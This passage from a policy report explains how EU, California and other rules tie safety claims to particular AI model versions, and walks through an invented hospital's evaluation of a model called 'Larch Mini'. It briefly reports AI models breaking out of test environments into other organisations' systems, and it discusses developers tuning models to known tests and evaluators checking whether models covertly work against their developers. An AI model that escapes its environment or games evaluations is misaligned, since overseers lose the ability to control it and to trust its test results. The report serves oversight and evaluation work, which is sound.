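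The full report would answer many of the officer's questions, but she won't see it, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercial secrets and details that would help attackers. The Code's list of contents for the full report doesn't mention snapshot identifiers, so even the AI Office may have to ask which snapshot produced a score.

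The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The Code's examples include serious incidents with a similar model, and further training, new tools or extra computing time that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the developer itself plans such a change, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

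The developer also has to send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed in the report.

### Relying on a similar model

The Code also has rules for relying on one model's assessment when releasing another. Larch can serve as a "safe reference model" if it has gone through the full risk assessment, the AI Office has its Model Report, and nobody has reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer may then treat a second model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given systemic risk if the second model meets three conditions.

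1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the second model could cause the harm.
2. The second model scores no higher than Larch on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference, for example in design, tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

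The developer also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

The Code sensibly requires developers to judge each risk separately, since two models can be similarly capable in biology but not in hacking. The second condition could also have applied to a case like gpt-5-thinking-mini, which did better than the larger model in its family at attacking simulated networks. But the third condition covers only differences that the developer knows about or has reasonable grounds to suspect. A developer that never checked whether Larch Mini refuses less often than Larch may not know that it does.

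A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment. The developer only needs to know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

A model that qualifies for all of its systemic risks needs much less documentation.

| Duty under the Code | Ordinary model with systemic risk | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
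|---|---|---|
| Model Report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with a justification of the similarity |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, unless the developer searches and finds none qualified | No |
| Update every six months | Yes, for the developer's most capable models | No |
| Published summary | Where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | No |

The officer might therefore find nothing about such a model even if the developer followed the Code exactly. If Larch later lost its status as a safe reference, perhaps after a serious incident, the developer would have six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped. The rule doesn't require the developer to warn customers during those six months.

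### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission couldn't penalise developers during the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent them to more than 30 developers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models, and others about copyright and transparency.

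By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU. The Commission would need to know which versions are available there to order the recall of one of them.

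The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on November 6. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

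It isn't clear that the Act applies to these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt it, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission counts development before release as part of a model's life, which may support that argument. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research or development before release.

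Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission hasn't announced a fine or a recall under these rules.

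### California's transparency reports

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it in *California's SB 53* as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total.

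The California Legislature's analysis says the law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law firm ZwillGen says the report's contents include the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can include all of this in a system card.

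The legislature left "substantially modified" undefined. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a change is substantial enough to need a new report. The developer therefore sets its own test, but it must follow the published framework, so the officer can read the test and see whether the developer seems to be complying with it.

No official has to approve a transparency report before the model comes out. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Large developers also send that office summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the rules.

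### New York, Illinois and China

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The state built it on California's framework, so developers there will probably face similar questions about which changes are substantial.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These would address a gap in California's approach, under which developers mostly report on themselves. The officer would still need to know what an auditor had examined, because an auditor could confirm that a developer follows its procedures without repeating any tests on Larch Mini.

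In China, a model's developer must file it with regulators, while a business that builds an application on a filed model goes through a simpler registration. Qian's study of the filings showed that the register is of limited use to someone interested in one version of a model.

### Three invented releases

Suppose the developer of Larch has signed the Code and earns more than $500 million a year. Training Larch took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the thresholds in both the EU and California. The developer then makes three releases.

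- In May, it releases Larch Mini, which had its own pre-training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations and also learned from Larch's answers.
- In June, it trains Larch further and serves the result under the same name.
- In July, it loosens Larch's biology filter, which had blocked too many harmless questions, and leaves the weights alone.

| Release | A separate model in the EU? | New risk assessment under the Code? | New report in California? |
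|---|---|---|---|
| Larch Mini | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Retrained Larch | No | If the change materially undermines the old justification | If the change is "substantial" |
| Looser filter | No | Probably, if the old justification relied on the filter | Unclear |

Larch Mini had its own pre-training run, so the Commission would probably consider it a separate model. The developer doesn't have to count the operations used to train Larch, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model in distillation. But the developer does have to count the operations used to generate Larch's answers, including any it discarded, unless the answers are publicly accessible. If generating them took another 6 × 10²⁴ operations, Larch Mini's total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold for systemic risk. The developer would then have to give the AI Office a Model Report,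 although it might be able to treat Larch Mini as similarly safe and publish nothing.

Larch Mini would be harder to classify if the developer had made it by cutting Larch down and retraining it, with no new pre-training run. It might then count as a version of Larch, in which case the developer would have to describe it in Larch's Model Report. The Commission mentions distillation as a technique that makes it harder to distinguish a new model from a version of an existing one, and its rules on counting computation allow a distilled model to be either the same model as its parent or a different one. The result under California's law could also change if Larch's original training run counted towards Larch Mini's total.

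The June release still counts as Larch in the EU, however much the developer trained it. Whether it needs a new risk assessment depends on the meaning of "materially". The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how hard a material change can be to judge. The newer checkpoint did better than the older one, but in too few attempts to establish a real difference. The Code requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the old justification no longer holds, which is a lower standard than statistical proof, so a developer with results like these would have a weak case for doing nothing.

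In California, the developer would apply the test in its own framework. If that test covers only dangerous capabilities, retraining that made Larch more sycophantic might not count as substantial, even though it could matter a great deal to patients.

The Code covers the July release fairly well. It treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, and it requires the developer to describe its safeguards in the Model Report. If the developer had told the AI Office that Larch's biological risks were acceptable because of the filter, loosening the filter could undermine that justification. If so, the developer would have to reassess the risks before making the change. It probably wouldn't have to do this if it were tightening the filter.

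SB 53 is less clear about filters because the duty concerns a modified version of a model, and the filter is outside the model. The developer could reasonably argue that Larch itself hasn't changed. A reader could reply that the public can now get more dangerous help, which the law is meant to reveal, but the wording fits the developer's argument better.

These duties would not necessarily produce a public account of how well the model answers patients' questions, which is what the officer most wants. The reports cover catastrophic or systemic risks. The Code requires every developer to consider four of these: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A filter that stopped catching wrong drug doses could harm the hospital's patients without triggering a new report in either place.

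### Whether the wording should be flexible

Lawmakers had good reasons to use words like "substantially" and "materially". The Commission's one-third threshold for customers' modifications is easy to check, but it can miss a small amount of training that weakens refusals. If it were applied to developers, it might also catch harmless changes, such as long training to improve Larch's Welsh. A fixed list of triggers would also go out of date. A list written in 2023 might have left out extra computing time for each answer, which has since become an important way to make models more capable.

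Strict rules could delay safety fixes. If a developer discovers a serious jailbreak, its customers want a better filter that day, without waiting for a full risk assessment. Under the Code, developers also don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

But flexible wording leaves the decision to the company that would have to pay for the new tests and delay its release. Two developers could make the same change, and only one might report it. Outsiders often can't detect the change, so they can't challenge the developer's judgement. The AI Office, however, can examine a decision later if it knows about the change, because developers that follow the Code must keep detailed records of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release.

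Flexible wording is easier to defend for new tests than for public notices. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests of systemic risk, so it makes sense to require those tests only when a change might matter. A dated notice that the biology filter has changed would take a few minutes to write, but the Code and SB 53 don't require one if the developer considers the change immaterial.

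## Ways to tie a safety claim to one version

Researchers have proposed more specific rules than the EU's and California's on which changes should prompt new tests, what a model's record should contain and who should check it. The hospital can write some of these rules into its contract and carry out others itself, without waiting for legislation.

### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace words like "material" and "substantial" with three triggers, each of which would create a different duty.

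| Trigger | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: scores on a set of benchmarks move by more than a set amount, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or the model gains a dangerous ability | After more training, Larch refuses 91% of dangerous requests instead of 98% | Evaluate the model fully again |
| Drift: answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Larch follows a required answer format less often | Update the documentation |
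| Component: the developer changes a system prompt, filter, router, tool, computing limit or similar part | The developer loosens Larch's biology filter | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed time |

Under these rules, the developer of Larch couldn't avoid disclosing a looser biology filter by calling the change immaterial. It would have to log the change and repeat its safety tests to find out whether the capability trigger also applied. Developers don't usually give such notices now. Eight of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study keep a public changelog, but only two use it to flag changes that affect safety.

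A log entry takes almost no time, but a full evaluation can take a month. A developer that produced a new snapshot every two weeks and spent four weeks evaluating each one would always have two evaluations under way, and its customers would get every improvement a month late. The triggers reduce this work and delay because the developer runs quick tests on every version and the full evaluation only when those tests show a large enough change.

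The choice of threshold matters, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. If a developer checked for drift every day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would update its documentation three or four times a year for a model that hadn't changed. A threshold that made false alarms ten times rarer would produce about one every three years, but the developer would also miss more small changes.

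The developer should compare each version with the last one it evaluated fully, rather than with the one just before it, because small changes can add up. If a two-percentage-point fall in the refusal rate sets off the capability trigger, five updates that each lower the rate by 1.5 points would never set it off if each were compared only with the one before, although the rate would have fallen from 98% to 90.5%.

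Abraham and Bucknall accept that developers may tune their models to the tests. Suppose Larch fails on 20 of 1,000 known prompts, and the developer trains it until it fails on only two. Its failure rate on those prompts has dropped from 2% to 0.2%, but it may still fail on 2% of prompts it has never seen. An outside tester with 500 secret prompts would then find about ten failures. If the true rate were 0.2%, the tester would expect one failure and would find ten or more less than once in a million tests. Rotating the prompts and giving qualified outsiders secret ones should therefore catch crude tuning, although Abraham and Bucknall don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

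They also expect developers to resist the triggers, which would raise costs, expose developers to audits and make it harder to change a model quickly. But they point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have to disclose changes and retest. Those examples show that such rules can work in industries with changing technology, but not where to set the thresholds for a chatbot, which its developer may change far more often than a manufacturer changes an aircraft.

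### A record of where a model came from

Triggers work best when one company runs the model and can be held responsible for changing it. For models whose weights anyone can download, Chae and colleagues propose a safety card, a form the developer fills in for each release.

The developer first records the base model and its checkpoint. It also names any other model whose answers or judgements it used in training, and states whether that model influenced the trained model's abilities, style or refusals. It then lists each stage of later training and whether the feedback came from people or from an AI model. Finally, it reports what the model did when testers made harmful requests directly, reworded them, presented them as role play, built up to them over several turns or used jailbreaks. The form has spaces for the number of prompts, the date and who or what graded the answers.

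A safety card for Larch Mini would have to disclose that the model was trained on Larch's answers. The officer would then know that some of Larch Mini's refusals might imitate Larch's, and that she should check whether it still refuses when the requests are reworded.

The form also has a health section, where the developer can tick separate boxes to say that the model avoids giving diagnoses without disclaimers, avoids giving treatment instructions, refers users to professionals and corrects medical misinformation. Another box records whether the developer tested the model for medical harm. The section has no space for a failure rate beside these boxes, and numerical benchmarks are optional throughout the form because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important. The officer could use the ticks to decide what to test, but she couldn't learn from them how often the model fails.

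Critics of compulsory disclosure argue that people often learn little from nutrition labels and privacy notices, which still cost money to produce. Chae and colleagues reply that safety cards are for technically capable readers. That answer is good for a company that builds software on open models, but weaker for a purchasing officer, who would probably need help to interpret a section on AI feedback. Chae and colleagues also concede that developers may disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the websites that host the models.

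A safety card also can't stop anyone from altering the weights. Chae and colleagues want the card to state that its findings apply only to one release and checkpoint, and want anyone who fine-tunes the model to retest it and replace the card. Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals has little reason to comply. Chae and colleagues suggest further work on digitally signed cards and on records that stay attached to a model as people modify it. A signature combined with a content hash could help an honest buyer notice that a card belongs to different weights, but it wouldn't prevent misuse.

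Sidhpurwala and colleagues would instead turn the system card into a running record. Each hazard the developer fixes would get its own identifier, as publicly known software security flaws do. The officer could then ask whether `larch-mini-2026-03-10` includes the fix for a particular hazard. An attacker could use the same record to find what still works on older snapshots, so the developer should give customers time to move to a fixed version before publishing the details.

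### Reports that state their conditions

The officer also needs to know how testers got each result. Abraham and Bucknall cite two proposals for standard reports. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is a standard for reporting capability tests in developers' model reports, and its current version covers chemistry and biology. Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed the same year, record an evaluation's context and methods so that readers can interpret it and decide how far to trust it.

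A report of this kind takes more work to write, and some details of a biology test might help an attacker. Describing the conditions of a bad test doesn't improve it, but it lets readers see that the test was bad.

METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, already discloses much of what it tested and under what terms. In June 2026, METR (2026) stated that it had tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. It also said that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Readers can consider those terms when deciding how much to trust the post. The description "final checkpoint" is still less useful to a customer than an identifier she can request.

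A report can also state when its conclusions should be reviewed again. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would automate research and development. METR promised another review if Anthropic changed the public version of its argument in ways that materially affected METR's opinions. For a hospital, a change to the model or its filters would matter at least as much as a change to the published argument.

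METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the exact dates of the assessment, February 16 to March 16. METR also states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader in November can therefore see that the findings are eight months old, and roughly how much the companies held back.

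### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers can't publish everything a reader would need to check their claims. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It proposes to show this information to outside evaluators, who would then publish their conclusions and the evidence they can share.

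The objection that disclosure could help attackers is much stronger against publishing a filter's rules than against publishing the date they changed. A developer can announce that date without explaining how to get past the filter. If even the announcement might encourage attackers, the developer can tell affected customers in confidence.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations that followed said that as recently as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

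By late November, the two companies had announced these arrangements, among others:

| Company | Evaluator | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assessing risks, incidents and practices | Six staff with employee-like access; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrower access; needs approval to publish |
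| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Testing whether models could covertly work against their developer | Six staff for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studying models' internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

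METR has broad access at Anthropic, but Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI's programme drew more criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest because its parent company is suing OpenAI. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme and thinks the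 four evaluators are good choices.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Readers of Apollo's reports should therefore be able to tell roughly where information is missing, though not what it is.

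Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what access evaluators should have.

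Embedded evaluators could help the hospital because, unlike outsiders, they might be able to compare the weights a developer tested with the weights it serves. This would fit the approach in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's stated safety claim. The claim could be that customers who request `larch-mini-2026-03-10` get the model described in the card.

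OpenAI's first assessments focus instead on models during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier. The evaluators' first reports may therefore contain little about the small model a hospital buys.

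### The hospital's test of Larch Mini

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital Larch Mini to draft answers to patients' questions about routine procedures. A nurse will read every draft before it goes out. The only safety document is the Larch card, which has no separate results for Larch Mini. The officer starts by listing what the card establishes and what she still has to find out.

| What the card establishes | What remains unknown | How to find out |
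|---|---|---|
| The developer reports that Larch refused 300 of 300 dangerous requests | Whether Larch Mini refuses as reliably | Send dangerous requests to the exact snapshot |
| Outside experts attacked Larch before its release | Which attacks work on Larch Mini | Have testers attack Larch Mini itself |
| Larch has a filter for dangerous biology | Whether the filter covers Larch Mini when the hospital uses the API | Get a written answer from the supplier, then test the served system |
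| Nothing about patients' questions | How often Larch Mini gives harmful medical advice | Have clinicians grade its answers |
| Nothing about snapshots or precision | Which model the hospital will receive | Get the identifier, the precision and a promise of notice before changes in the contract |

The supplier confirms in writing that the hospital will get `larch-mini-2026-03-10` at 16-bit precision, with the filter switched on. The hospital then tests that snapshot with the API and instructions it plans to use with patients. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, warns that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the tested settings.

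For the main test, clinicians write 3,000 realistic questions. The questions include the situations on Chae and colleagues' form, such as requests for a diagnosis, questions about treatment, medical misinformation and signs of a crisis. Two clinicians judge each answer without seeing each other's verdicts. At three minutes per answer for each clinician, the judging takes 300 clinician hours.

Before the test, the hospital decides that it will start a supervised trial only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of drafts are seriously harmful. Larch Mini gives nine seriously harmful answers, which puts the upper bound at about 0.52%, so it fails. Seven of the nine are about whether to stop taking blood thinners before a procedure.

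The hospital adds an instruction to pass all such questions to a nurse. It can't reuse the old questions, because it has adjusted the system to fit them, so the clinicians write 3,000 new ones and spend another 300 hours grading the answers. This time Larch Mini gives two seriously harmful answers, and the upper bound is about 0.21%.

The officer then writes a record that someone else can check.

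| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `larch-mini-2026-03-10`, through the supplier's API, at 16-bit precision according to the supplier |
| Safeguards | Version 2 of the hospital's instructions; the supplier's filter as of September 7, 2026; a nurse reads every draft |
| Date | September 7–18, 2026 |
| Test conditions | 3,000 new questions, one answer each, at the settings planned for patients; two clinicians grade each answer |
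| Result | Two seriously harmful answers; 95% upper bound of 0.21% |
| Earlier result | Nine in 3,000 with version 1 of the instructions |
| Claim | Safe enough for a trial of 2,000 supervised conversations about routine procedures |
| What voids the claim | A new snapshot, host, precision, filter or set of instructions; nine or more seriously harmful drafts during the trial; or six months without a new test |

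The failed test belongs in the record because a hospital that kept testing until it passed would eventually pass by luck. The limit of nine harmful drafts comes from the upper bound of 0.21%. At that rate, the hospital would expect about four seriously harmful drafts in 2,000 conversations and would see nine or more less than 3% of the time.

The claim is deliberately modest. If nurses catch nine out of ten harmful drafts, the upper bound still allows a seriously harmful answer to reach a patient in about one of every 4,800 conversations. That is about 20 times the one-in-100,000 limit the hospital might want for routine use. The clinicians have to decide whether the trial is worth that risk, and the hospital would need far more evidence before expanding the service.

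An auditor with the record, the instructions and the questions could repeat the test. The hospital should keep the questions private so that the developer can't tune the model to them, but it can publish a hash of the file to prove later that nobody changed them. The auditor would still have to trust that the supplier uses the same weights for that identifier. The officer therefore also records Larch Mini's answers during the test as a baseline, and the hospital pauses the trial if later answers differ noticeably.

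In October, the supplier writes that it has loosened the filter because it was blocking harmless questions. The change may well help patients, but the claim in the hospital's record no longer applies. Nurses go back to writing the answers themselves until the clinicians have tested Larch Mini with the new filter. If the hospital thinks some filter changes are too minor to justify another 300 hours of grading, it should specify those exceptions before the next trial begins, before it knows which changes the supplier will make.
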